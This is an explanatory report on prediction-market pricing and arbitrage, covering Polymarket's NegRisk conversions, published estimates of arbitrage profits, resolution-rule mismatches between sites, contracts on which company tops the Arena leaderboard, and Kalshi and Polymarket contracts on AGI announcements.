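A trader who buys all three No shares for $1.93 will collect $2, but might have to wait until the market resolves. Polymarket removes the wait with a program called the NegRisk ("negative risk") adapter, though its newer markets use a different program for the same purpose. The adapter exchanges a No share in one outcome for a Yes share in every other outcome of the same market. The swap is fair because if the model does not come out by 30 June, one of the other two outcomes must win.

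A trader who holds one No share in each of k outcomes can convert them together into k − 1 dollars plus one Yes share in each remaining outcome (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026, *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*). For example, No shares in the first two date ranges become $1 plus a Yes share in each remaining outcome. Before and after conversion, the position pays $1 if the milestone falls in either of those two ranges and $2 otherwise.

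| When the model is released | The two No shares pay | $1 in cash plus Yes on "later or never" |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June | $0 + $1 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| 1 July to 31 December | $1 + $0 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| Later or never | $1 + $1 = $2 | $1 + $1 = $2 |

At the prices above, the trader buys those two No shares for 65 and 55 cents, converts them into $1 and a "later or never" share, and sells that share for 27 cents. The trader spends $1.20 and receives $1.27 within seconds. Converting all three No shares gives $2 in cash, with no share left to sell.

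The adapter does not work in the other direction, so someone who buys all three Yes shares for 95 cents has to hold them, with the money locked up, until the market resolves. Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype of the missing conversion, and it needed little extra computation. The main obstacle is the placeholders, because a No share in an outcome that can never win is worth a dollar. The program would have to exclude those outcomes or it would give money away. Kalshi instead refunds collateral that a trader's combined positions cannot lose.

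The adapter is useful for AI markets with a single winner, such as which company will lead a ranking on a given day. It doesn't help with deadline ladders, because a release in June makes the June, September and December contracts all resolve Yes, so a No share in one is not equivalent to Yes shares in the others.

### How much arbitrageurs have made

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of arbitrage profits on Polymarket, about $40 million from contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025.

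| Type of trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No on one question for less than a dollar | $5.9 million |
| Selling Yes and No on one question for more than a dollar | $4.7 million |
| Buying No shares in a market with several outcomes | $17.3 million |
| Buying Yes shares in a market with several outcomes | $11.1 million |
| Selling shares in a market with several outcomes | $0.6 million |
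| Trading between two related markets | $0.1 million |

Ten accounts made about a fifth of the arbitrage profits. The most successful made $2 million from about 4,000 transactions, which suggests automated trading.

Only about $95,000 came from trades between separate markets, the category that would include deadline ladders. But the researchers' method could not have found a ladder. To limit the number of comparisons, they paired only markets on the same topic with the same end date, and the contracts in a ladder have different end dates. They also required some group of outcomes in one market to match a group in the other exactly. A ladder doesn't meet that requirement either, because a release by June implies a release by December, but not the other way round.

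Their search was an early use of language models to find linked markets. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model the outcomes of each pair of markets and asked for every combination of true and false that could occur. Two unrelated markets with three and four outcomes can end in 12 ways. If fewer than 12 are possible, the markets are logically linked. The researchers first tested the model on 128 election markets designed so that exactly one outcome had to be true. It gave a usable answer for 124 and the correct one for 101.

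The researchers then ran the model on 46,360 pairs of markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election. The model flagged 1,576 pairs as linked, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely connected, such as who would win a swing state and who would win the presidency. The most profitable of the 13 paired a market on the Republican candidate's winning margin with one on which parties would control the presidency, the House and the Senate. Traders made about $60,000 from it. Today's stronger models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the results suggest that true logical links between separately written markets were rare outside ladders and similar series.

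The $40 million figure needs more caution. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases as one arbitrage if the same account made them within a window they put at about an hour. If a trader buys Yes at 40 cents and then, half an hour later, buys No at 55 after some news, the two shares cost 95 cents and the method records a 5-cent arbitrage profit. But the trader held an ordinary bet for that half hour. If the news had gone the other way, No might have cost 65 cents and the pair $1.05, and the method does not subtract such losses. In markets with several outcomes, the researchers also counted purchases as arbitrage when traders left out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing shares would have cost.

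Gebele and colleagues applied much stricter rules in August 2026. They counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the No shares within about ten seconds beforehand, and a set of shares held for settlement only if it was complete and the trader had assembled it within ten minutes. For the same year that Saguillo and colleagues studied, they found $291,424 in arbitrage profit, about 1% of the earlier $29 million estimate for markets with several outcomes.

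Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as arbitrage. The smaller figure leaves out real profits from traders who assembled their shares slowly or incompletely, while the larger one includes a good deal of profit from skill and luck. $291,424 is a much closer estimate of risk-free profit. Fees explain none of the difference, because Polymarket first charged them in January 2026, according to Dune, a blockchain data company.

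Gebele and colleagues left out trades between Yes and No on the same question. Polymarket treats an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents as an offer to sell No at 60, so the two sides share a single order book. The researchers checked more than 300 million messages from a week of Polymarket's market-data feed and found only 20 mismatches, which they attribute to glitches in the feed. This suggests that much of the $10.6 million in the first two rows of the table came from buying or selling the two sides at different times.

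Across their whole sample, which extends well beyond that year, Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million of profit, of which $1.09 million came from conversions and $32,283 from holding complete sets to the end. Of the conversion profit, $205,531 came from conversions that returned only cash. The others usually left the trader with Yes shares, some of which the researchers valued at estimated market prices, so not all of the profit was certain. They excluded $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, which looked more like a transfer between related accounts than trading.

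Competition has made each trade less profitable. The median profit on a conversion was about a dollar until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents in early 2026.

To see which arbitrage opportunities remained, the researchers replayed order books from sampled hours in April and May 2026, accounting for fees and the number of shares on offer at each price. They found 2,098 episodes in which Yes shares were too cheap compared with the equivalent No shares, and only 36 of the reverse. The adapter is the likely reason, since it lets traders cash in on cheap No shares at once but not on cheap Yes shares. Of the 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. These mispricings can therefore last a long time when traders must wait for the market to resolve to profit from them.

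### Contracts that only look the same

Some apparent contradictions between prices come from differences in the contracts' resolution rules. In mid-August, a trader who was sure that Astra was GPT-6 could have bought No on Astra by 30 September for 22 cents and Yes on GPT-6 by the same date for 43 cents. The pair cost 65 cents and seemed certain to pay a dollar.

| What OpenAI does by 30 September | No on Astra | Yes on GPT-6 | The pair pays |
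|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Astra as GPT-6 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Releases Astra under a name that does not count as GPT-6 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Releases neither | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Releases GPT-6 as a different model, without Astra | $1 | $1 | $2 |

The pair loses everything if OpenAI chooses another name. Ignoring the unlikely outcome in the last row, the prices imply a 35% chance of that (100 − 22 − 43). The apparent 35-cent profit was compensation for taking that risk. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, so the trader would have won, but the bet depended on a guess about branding.

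Such differences are common between sites, although under the law of one price identical goods should cost the same. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms, again using language models to match them. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform, and even when these contracts were heavily traded, their prices typically remained 2–4% out of line after trading costs.

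Two contracts with the same title can have different sources, cutoff times, or rules for cancellations and disputes. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes's software classed the contracts as equivalent, and so did the person who checked its work.

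In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on news organisations calling the race for him, while Kalshi's depended on his inauguration the following January. Buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi would pay a dollar if both events happened or neither did, and two dollars if news organisations called the race for Trump but he never took office. Before election night, the pair cost about 97 cents on average and sometimes as little as 93, including trading costs.

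Gebele and Matthes treat this as a guaranteed profit, though they mention in a footnote that the networks could conceivably call the race against a candidate who later takes office. Both shares would then be worthless. The trade costs 97 cents, so it breaks even if the chance of this happening is 3%, and few people would have thought it nearly that likely. The gap probably had more to do with practical obstacles. The two sites served largely different customers, and traders couldn't cancel a position on one against a position on the other, so they had to pay for both in full and wait.

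In a simulation by the same researchers, a trader who always bought the highest-yielding pair of equivalent contracts would have multiplied the starting money by about 13 in 800 days. But the pairs with the largest gaps are also the most likely to have an overlooked difference in their rules, as in the weather station example. Because the entire return came from 15 trades, one mismatched pair could have ruined it.

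Price comparisons between AI contracts are safest within a single series, where the contracts share a resolution rule and differ only in their deadlines. Across series or sites, a price gap could come from differences in the model named, the definition of a public release, the time zone of the deadline, or the leaderboard used to settle the question.

### Consistent prices can still be wrong

Arbitrage keeps related prices consistent, to within trading costs, but it does not make them accurate. The July prices for GPT-6 were in ascending order at 15%, 35% and 77%, but so would prices of 1%, 2% and 3%, or 90%, 95% and 99%, have been. A trader who thinks a whole ladder is too optimistic has no arbitrage to exploit and can act on that opinion only by buying No and risking a loss. In *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2026) therefore proposes measuring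 consistency and forecasting accuracy separately.

Arbitrage can still help good information spread between contracts. Suppose the 31 August contract stands at 11% and the 30 September contract at 43%, and an employee who has seen the launch schedule buys August Yes until it reaches 60%. Arbitrageurs will then buy August No and September Yes until the August price is no longer above the September price. Their trades bring the employee's information into the September price even if they know nothing about the launch.

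Arbitrageurs would make the same trades if the buyer were a rich enthusiast who had misread a rumour. Arbitrage doesn't show which price was wrong. It pushes the August price down and the September price up, and whichever has fewer standing offers moves further. In a thinly traded set of deadlines, a mistake at one can therefore distort the forecast for the others.

A market's payouts can be consistent with each other and still not match what happened. Saguillo and colleagues describe Polymarket's market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's structure allowed only one outcome to resolve Yes. A trader with a Yes share in every outcome collected the usual dollar, while traders who had backed only the champion whose outcome resolved No got nothing.

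## Which company has the best AI model: month-end rankings and "first at any time" questions

Ties like the one at the World Blitz Chess Championship are also a risk in contracts on AI rankings, because the leading models often have nearly equal ratings. Each month Polymarket asks which company has the best AI model, and exactly one company must win. The rules therefore specify which ranking to use, with which settings, at what time, and how to break ties.

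### What counts as the best model

The contracts use the text leaderboard of Arena, which was called LMArena until January 2026, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). It appears as Chatbot Arena in older contracts. Voters compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, and Arena converts the votes into ratings. By early July 2026 it had 7.15 million votes on 369 models.

Under the rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the winner was the company that owned the top-ranked model on Arena at noon US Eastern time on 30 June 2026. If Arena had been offline then, the market would have been resolved using the first check after the site came back.

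The result can depend on style control, a setting that adjusts ratings for features such as length and headings so that models gain less from long, neatly formatted answers. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reports that in November 2024 a Gemini model shared first place without the adjustment but came fourth with it. Arena applies style control by default, but Polymarket's main contracts use the ranking without it.

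Polymarket runs a separate series with style control on. Its rules appear in Accrue's listing of Polymarket contracts, *Which company has top AI model end of November?* On 4 June 2026, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* showed Anthropic at 79.7% with style control off. A day later, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* showed Anthropic at 74% with style control on. The difference may mean very little, because the second price had risen 8 cents in 24 hours and only $36,000 had ever traded on that contract.

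Polymarket has also changed which column of the Arena table decides the winner. The contracts for October 2025 and January 2026, as reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* and *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, paid on the highest Arena score, with ties going to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. The June 2026 contract uses Arena's rank instead. Ties in rank are broken by score, including decimals that the table doesn't show, and then by alphabetical order.

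The switch to rank should make little difference, because ranks depend on scores. The highest-scoring model should always be first or tied for first, and ties are broken by score. The hidden decimals probably matter more. Under the old rule, if models from Google and xAI had both shown a score of 1,500, Google could have won on alphabetical order. The rules for *What organization will top the LLM*, a Manifold question about the end of 2025, called for naming joint winners instead.

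Polymarket also offers contracts on second and third place, and one company can win several of these at once because Arena ranks individual models. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has second best AI model end of June?* had Anthropic at 68%, while Anthropic's price for first place was 69.6%. These prices can consistently add up to more than 100% because the same company can hold both places. In early July, TechCentral found Anthropic models in all of the top five places.

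Each Kalshi contract names one model, so all the contracts listed for a month can resolve No. This happened in July, September and October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), which gives the results since August 2025.

### Why the months do not form a ladder

A company can lead in June and not in July, so no ordering rule connects the monthly contracts. On 17 May 2026, the June contract and Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of May?* had these prices:

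| Company | First on 31 May | First on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 93% | 69.6% |
| Google | 8% | 21% |
| OpenAI | about 1% | 7% |

In a deadline ladder, traders could make a guaranteed profit from Anthropic's lower price for the later date. Here the lower price only means that Anthropic was ahead and its rivals had more time to catch up by the end of June.

Dividing one price by the other gave a conditional probability for GPT-6, but it doesn't here. To find the chance that Anthropic leads on 30 June given that it leads on 31 May, a reader would need the chance that it leads on both dates, and no contract pays on that. The two prices do limit that chance to between 62.6% (93 + 69.6 − 100) and 69.6%. Dividing both limits by 93%, the price for 31 May, puts the conditional probability between 67% and 75%.

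That range is narrow only because both of Anthropic's prices were high. Google's chance of leading on both dates could have been anything from zero to 8%, so the prices put no limits on the chance that it would keep a lead it held on 31 May.

The year-end contract shows the same pattern over a longer period. On 14 June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. A day later, CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) showed the same companies at 89.9%, 6.5% and 2.8% for the end of June. The year-end prices came from just $11,618 of trading, but Anthropic's lower year-end price makes sense because six more months would bring many new models.

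### First on the day or first at any time

Polymarket also asks which companies will have a #1 AI model at any time before a deadline. In the June 2026 version, listed on a Hindi-language Polymarket page, each company's contract pays if the company has the highest score "for any amount of time" by 30 June, even if it is tied for first.

A company that leads at noon on 30 June has also led at some time by the end of that day. Its by-date contract should therefore cost at least as much as its snapshot contract, just as a later deadline should cost at least as much as an earlier one on a ladder. (A long Arena outage could break the link, since the snapshot might then depend on a check in July.) The prices on 17 May satisfied this rule:

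| Company | First on 30 June | First at any time by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69.6% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 11% |
| xAI | 1.4% | 5% |

For OpenAI, the 4-point gap is the chance that it would take first place and lose it again before the check. The 11% includes every way of leading on 30 June, so dividing 7% by 11% gives the implied chance, 64%, that OpenAI would lead on that date given that it led at any point up to then. Traders therefore expected a new leader to have a fairly good chance of staying in front for the rest of a six-week period.

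Anthropic's gap means something different because the company had already led, which settled its by-date question. The 30-point gap therefore reflects traders' estimate of about a 30% chance that another company would be ahead at the 30 June check.

The xAI prices would imply that if xAI took first place at some point, it had only a 28% chance of leading on 30 June. It's hard to see why xAI would lose a lead so much more easily than OpenAI. More likely, by-date contracts on unlikely winners were overpriced. Mistral, a French AI company, was priced at 4% on the by-date question and below 1% on the snapshot.

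By-date prices for different companies can add up to more than 100% because several companies can win. In mid-May 2026, the prices in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* added up to about 250%. If the prices are read as probabilities, their sum is the expected number of listed companies that will lead at least once, so traders expected two or three of the 14 companies to do so by the end of the year. The list didn't include Anthropic, the leader at the time.

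That expectation was probably too high. Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 139 of the 250 points, and the other 111 came from 11 companies priced between 7% and 15% each. The Alibaba contract showed 9%, though nobody had traded it. Even Google's price was easy to move. Orrery's *The market moved* records a 7-point fall to 71 cents in one day in May, with $307 of volume.

The December rule also doesn't give a start date. Google led at the end of January 2026, so a literal reader could have argued in May that Google already had its #1 model "by December 31, 2026". A price of 77% makes sense only if traders thought the question covered only the time after it opened on 30 April, or weren't sure that January counted. Google returned to first place in October, so the start date no longer mattered for that contract.

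### Two changes of leader

Google won Polymarket's contract every month from August 2025 to January 2026. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* describes how Gemini 3 Pro reached the top of the text ranking. That release changed the winner on Kalshi from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but it didn't change the winner on Polymarket because Google owned both models.

In late December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic then won the February contract with Claude Opus 4.6 and went on winning until September. The June prices show how far expectations moved:

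| Date | Google | Anthropic | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 65% | | |
| 17 May 2026 | 21% | 69.6% | $5.9 million |
| 4 June | 14.5% | 79.7% | $8.0 million |
| 15 June | 6.5% | 89.9% | $15.0 million |
| 30 June | Lost | Won | $22.3 million |

Anthropic's price rose by 20 points in the four weeks to 15 June. A leader's snapshot price should rise as the deadline approaches, even if nothing happens, because rivals have less time to overtake it. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June may also have contributed to the rise.

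Traders also didn't expect Google's recovery. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that Kalshi's year-end contract had Claude at 66.2% on 14 August, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%, which left about 10% for all other candidates, including Google's Gemini. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October and Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Google won the October contract, and by 24 November it was at 97.25% in the November contract, with Anthropic at 1.45%.

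In both cases, traders looking several months ahead favoured the current leader, but another company overtook it. Two cases are far too few to show that such prices are biased. Google's losses in March and June also came from the same change of leader, so they shouldn't count as two separate errors.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how carefully traders set the June prices. Nearly two-thirds of it came after 4 June, when the result was becoming clear. Of the volume up to 17 May, about half was on ten companies then priced below 1%. Some of those trades may have been made when the companies' chances looked better, but many probably came from people buying a near-certain No to earn a fraction of a cent per share.

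DeFi Rate's totals for Polymarket add up to about $110 million from August 2025 to February 2026. Asterisk counted $25 million for contracts on the top lab over a longer period, so the two must have included different markets or measured volume differently.

### How a few votes can decide a contract

Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each vote as a match between two models. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

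1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 30-point lead means winning about 54% of votes, ignoring ties. In July 2026, TechCentral found that roughly 30 points separated the first and tenth models, so voters would have preferred the tenth to the first nearly half the time.

Small leads are also uncertain. In mid-November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,526 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,522 ± 5. If these are the usual 95% margins of error and the errors are independent, there was about a 24% chance that Argon's true rating was higher. Changing about 25 of Carbon's 4,273 votes from wins to losses would have erased its 4-point lead.

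Whether Carbon or Argon ranked first made no difference on Polymarket, since both belong to Google. Meta's best model was 15 points behind Carbon, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Kalshi has separate contracts for Carbon and Argon, so a few votes could decide who got paid there.

Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026) also listed models separately, and even treated one model's settings as separate outcomes. On 23 August, Claude Opus 5 stood at 53% on its "high" setting and 45% on "max". Traders gave everything else only about a 4% chance, so the prices were almost entirely a forecast of which setting voters would happen to prefer by a few points. Kalshi's August contract resolved to "max".

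For December 2026, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 am and Polymarket at noon, so an update between the two could produce different leaders. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then number of votes, then earlier release date, whereas Polymarket uses score and then alphabetical order. People who work at Arena might know about an update in advance, but the rules in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* (2026), a listing of a Kalshi contract, bar employees of the organisation that supplies the result from trading.

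### First place and capability

Arena measures which answers people like, and TechCentral points out that these are not always correct. Anthropic's models show this difference. Opus 4.6 kept winning Kalshi's contract in May and June 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. In July, Opus 4.8 led a test of realistic office work by 121 points, according to TechCentral. But IT之家's November list had Opus 4.6 in sixth place on text, Opus 4.7 in eighth and Opus 4.8 in 27th.

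Other rankings also differ on which company is ahead. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Google led Arena's text ranking at the time. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text on IT之家's list, but GPT-6 Astra was fifth for building web pages.

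Critics have also questioned whether Arena treats developers equally. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place, but the version Meta released to the public placed much lower. LMArena replied that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. A developer that tests many variants can choose to publish only the best one. LMArena answered that private testing was open to all developers, that some chose to submit more models than others, and that it published scores only for models the public could use.

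Equal access does not remove the statistical problem. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a 10-point margin of error, the luckiest will score about 10 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually correct that error, but not an advantage that comes from choosing the variant whose manner voters like best, because new voters will probably like it too.

Arena's style control partly addresses that complaint, but the main contracts on both exchanges use the rankings without it. As a result, the contracts measure capability somewhat less well than Arena's default leaderboard.

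Because voters' tastes and private testing affect Arena rankings, the prices are weak evidence about which company has the most capable model. They can still be good forecasts of who will be first on Arena, since traders can take both factors into account. A change of leader is more informative than a month without one. Anthropic's rise in February and Google's in October both followed major releases, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Anthropic still won that month's contract.

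## Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement: distant deadlines and locked-up money

Monthly ranking contracts tie up traders' money for a few weeks. Kalshi also sells contracts on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI. The most distant of these runs to the end of 2030, so someone who bought it in spring 2026 may wait more than four years for the payout, and that wait affects what the contract is worth today.

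### Two series that pay on an announcement

"When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" is a ladder of contracts with deadlines at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2029. The title is misleading because these contracts, like Polymarket's, pay on an announcement. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract with the last deadline resolves Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by 31 December 2029, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Unlike some of the forecasting questions in the next section, the listed rule doesn't define AGI or require a model to pass a test, so OpenAI's announcement is enough for the contract to resolve Yes.

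Kalshi's other series asks whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI, with deadlines on the first day of a quarter. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed prices for five deadlines between April 2028 and January 2031. If the title is taken literally, even a tiny start-up's press release could settle the market, so the price also depends on whose announcements Kalshi would accept.

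Polymarket's contract covers only 2026. Under the rule in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" must announce that it has created AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. This wording is looser than Kalshi's because one executive's statement could be enough, and press coverage could be used to interpret it.

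Sites that track these contracts disagree about how much this matters. ClearMarket gives the rule a C for clarity because the rule lists several sources but doesn't specify which one prevails if they conflict. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates the resolution risk as low.

### Who gains from saying "AGI"

Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, notes that clauses in contracts at OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether someone had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to be careful about announcing AGI, because doing so could have started a dispute with Microsoft, its most important partner. The AGI agreement between the two companies ended in April 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*.

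Without the clause, OpenAI has less to lose from an announcement, but it also has less to gain because it can no longer use one to change its terms with Microsoft. Polymarket's price fell from 16% in late April to 12% on 3 June, which gives no sign that traders thought an announcement had become more likely.

The remaining incentives are mostly about publicity. A company that claims AGI will impress some customers and investors, but critics will list what its model gets wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, got much of the publicity without quite making the claim. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything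 in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes.

Brockman's statement looks like a No under Kalshi's rule, which requires an announcement by OpenAI. He gave a personal opinion when he had the chance to make a formal declaration.

Holders of Yes on Polymarket have a better case. A company's president is clearly an official representative, and some outlets reported Brockman's words as a plain claim, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But Fried reported that Brockman was leaving users to decide whether Astra was AGI, and Fortune (2026) quoted his more cautious remark that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. No still seems the better reading, but UMA voters could disagree in a case like this. The same briefing could in principle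 lead to a Yes on one site and a No on the other.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was much less careful in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman released on 22 March 2026, saying, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. As Jacobs recounts, Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

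Kalshi's prices barely reacted. Octagon AI recorded Yes and No prices shortly before Nvidia's conference in mid-March. Buying No at 57 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 43, so each pair of prices gives the bid and ask for a Yes share.

| OpenAI announces AGI | Bid and ask before Huang's remark | Price on 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 and 16 cents | 15 cents |
| Before 2028 | 27 and 28 cents | 26 cents |
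| Before 2030 | 43 and 48 cents | 44 cents |

Octagon AI put the chance for the last deadline at 48%, which was the ask price. Comparing that with 44% in April shows an apparent 4-point fall, although 44 cents was within the March range.

Nothing happened, which makes sense because Huang does not speak for OpenAI. His remark that "we" had achieved AGI could have been a bigger problem for the any-company series, since he runs a company. But six days after the interview, those contracts were still trading between 48% and 62%. They would have been close to 100% if traders had expected Kalshi to accept his remark as an announcement.

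Huang repeated the claim on 6 September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-6 Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. This was clearer than his March remark but less relevant to the contracts. He was praising a customer's model, not announcing that Nvidia had built AGI, and OpenAI's contracts depend on what OpenAI says. His incentives also differ from OpenAI's, because enthusiasm about AGI helps Nvidia sell chips and Nvidia does not have to defend a particular model.

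### The OpenAI prices year by year

On 3 April 2026 the OpenAI ladder stood at 15%, 26% and 44%. By the same calculation as for GPT-6, the chance of an announcement in 2027, if there is none in 2026, is

(26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 11 / 85 ≈ 13%

The last two deadlines are two years apart. The chance of no announcement was 74% by the end of 2027 and 56% by the end of 2029, so if the hazard rate, h, is the same in both years, then

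(1 − h)² = 56 / 74, so h = 1 − √0.757 ≈ 13%

Traders therefore seemed to expect a steady 13% chance a year from 2027 to 2029. For the rest of 2026, they put the chance at 15% over just under nine months, which is equivalent to almost 20% a year. There is no obvious reason for OpenAI to be more likely to announce AGI in 2026 than in 2028, when its models will presumably be much better. Either traders expected a marketing claim soon, or the contract with the nearest deadline was overpriced.

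The history of that price supports the second explanation. At the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. If the daily chance of an announcement is constant and none comes, a contract that starts the year at 13% should fall to about 10% by 3 April and below 8% by 3 June. Kalshi's was at 15% in April and Polymarket's at 12% in June. AI improved in those months, so traders may have had good reason to become more optimistic, but prices would also have stayed high if few people had bothered to push them down.

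By 8 June, according to Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*, OpenAI's chances had risen to 28.8% before 2028 and 46% before 2030. The hazard for 2028 and 2029 had hardly changed:

1 − √(54 / 71.2) ≈ 13% a year

That listing gave no price for the 2026 deadline, but Polymarket's 12% from five days earlier can serve as an estimate. The chance for 2027 is then (28.8 − 12) / 88, or 19%, up from 13% in April. Some of the increase comes from mixing prices from two sites. If Kalshi's own price for 2026 was still 15%, the chance for 2027 was 16%.

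Differences of a few percentage points in the annual hazard are too small to take seriously, because the bid-ask spread alone can produce them. With the 2028 deadline held at 26%, moving the 2030 price from March's bid of 43 cents to its ask of 48 cents raises the annual hazard for 2028 and 2029 from 12% to 16%.

### "Any company" cannot be worth less than "OpenAI"

A contract on any company announcing AGI should cost at least as much as the OpenAI contract with the same deadline, because an OpenAI announcement would resolve both to Yes. This is the same ordering rule that applies to a ladder of deadlines, except that the broader contract covers more companies instead of a longer period.

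If the any-company contract were cheaper than the OpenAI contract, a trader could make the same kind of trade as on a ladder by buying Yes on any company and No on OpenAI. The pair would pay two dollars if another company announced AGI and OpenAI did not, and one dollar otherwise, provided that Kalshi judged an OpenAI announcement the same way for both contracts.

The real prices satisfied the rule. For the deadline at the end of 2029, the any-company contract was at 57% on 28 March and the OpenAI contract was at 44% six days later. Even at the mid-March ask of 48 cents, the OpenAI contract was 9 cents cheaper. Together, the prices of 57 and 44 imply a 13% chance that another company would announce AGI by then and OpenAI would not. Dividing 44 by 57 gives a 77% chance that, if any company announced AGI by then, OpenAI would also do so, though not necessarily first.

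Prices in the any-company ladder were out of order, at 51% for 1 April 2028 but 48% for 1 July 2028. A trader who could buy No on April for 49 cents and Yes on July for 48 cents would make at least 3 cents before fees.

Fees would have wiped out that profit. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) explains that, until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers by the formula that Polymarket now uses, but at a rate of 0.07. At that rate, the fees on the two shares come to 3.5 cents, more than the 3-cent profit. Even without fees, the trader might have to wait two years to earn 3 cents on 97, or about 1.5% a year, which is usually less than a savings account pays.

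Prices for the later deadlines rise with time, as they should, but the increases are implausibly uneven. The price was 48% for July 2028, 56% for January 2029, 57% for January 2030 and 62% for January 2031. Read as probabilities, these prices imply that the chance of an announcement, given none earlier, was 15% in the second half of 2028, 2% in all of 2029 and 12% in 2030. There is no obvious reason for the chance to fall so sharply in 2029. The contracts for January 2029 and January 2030 had probably traded at different times, and nobody had brought their prices back into line.

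The two series are also hard to reconcile. The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2028 stood at 26%, while the any-company contract, with a deadline only three months later, stood at 51%. Between those deadlines and the end of 2029, OpenAI's chance rose by 18 points and the any-company chance by 6. This is possible if traders thought an OpenAI announcement in 2028 or 2029 would probably follow a rival's, but that seems a strange thing to expect of this company.

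### What it costs to wait

Capital lock-up, the cost of having money tied up until a contract resolves, explains why traders leave such oddities alone. A trader who could earn a yearly return r elsewhere should pay at most

chance of winning × 1 / (1 + r)^T

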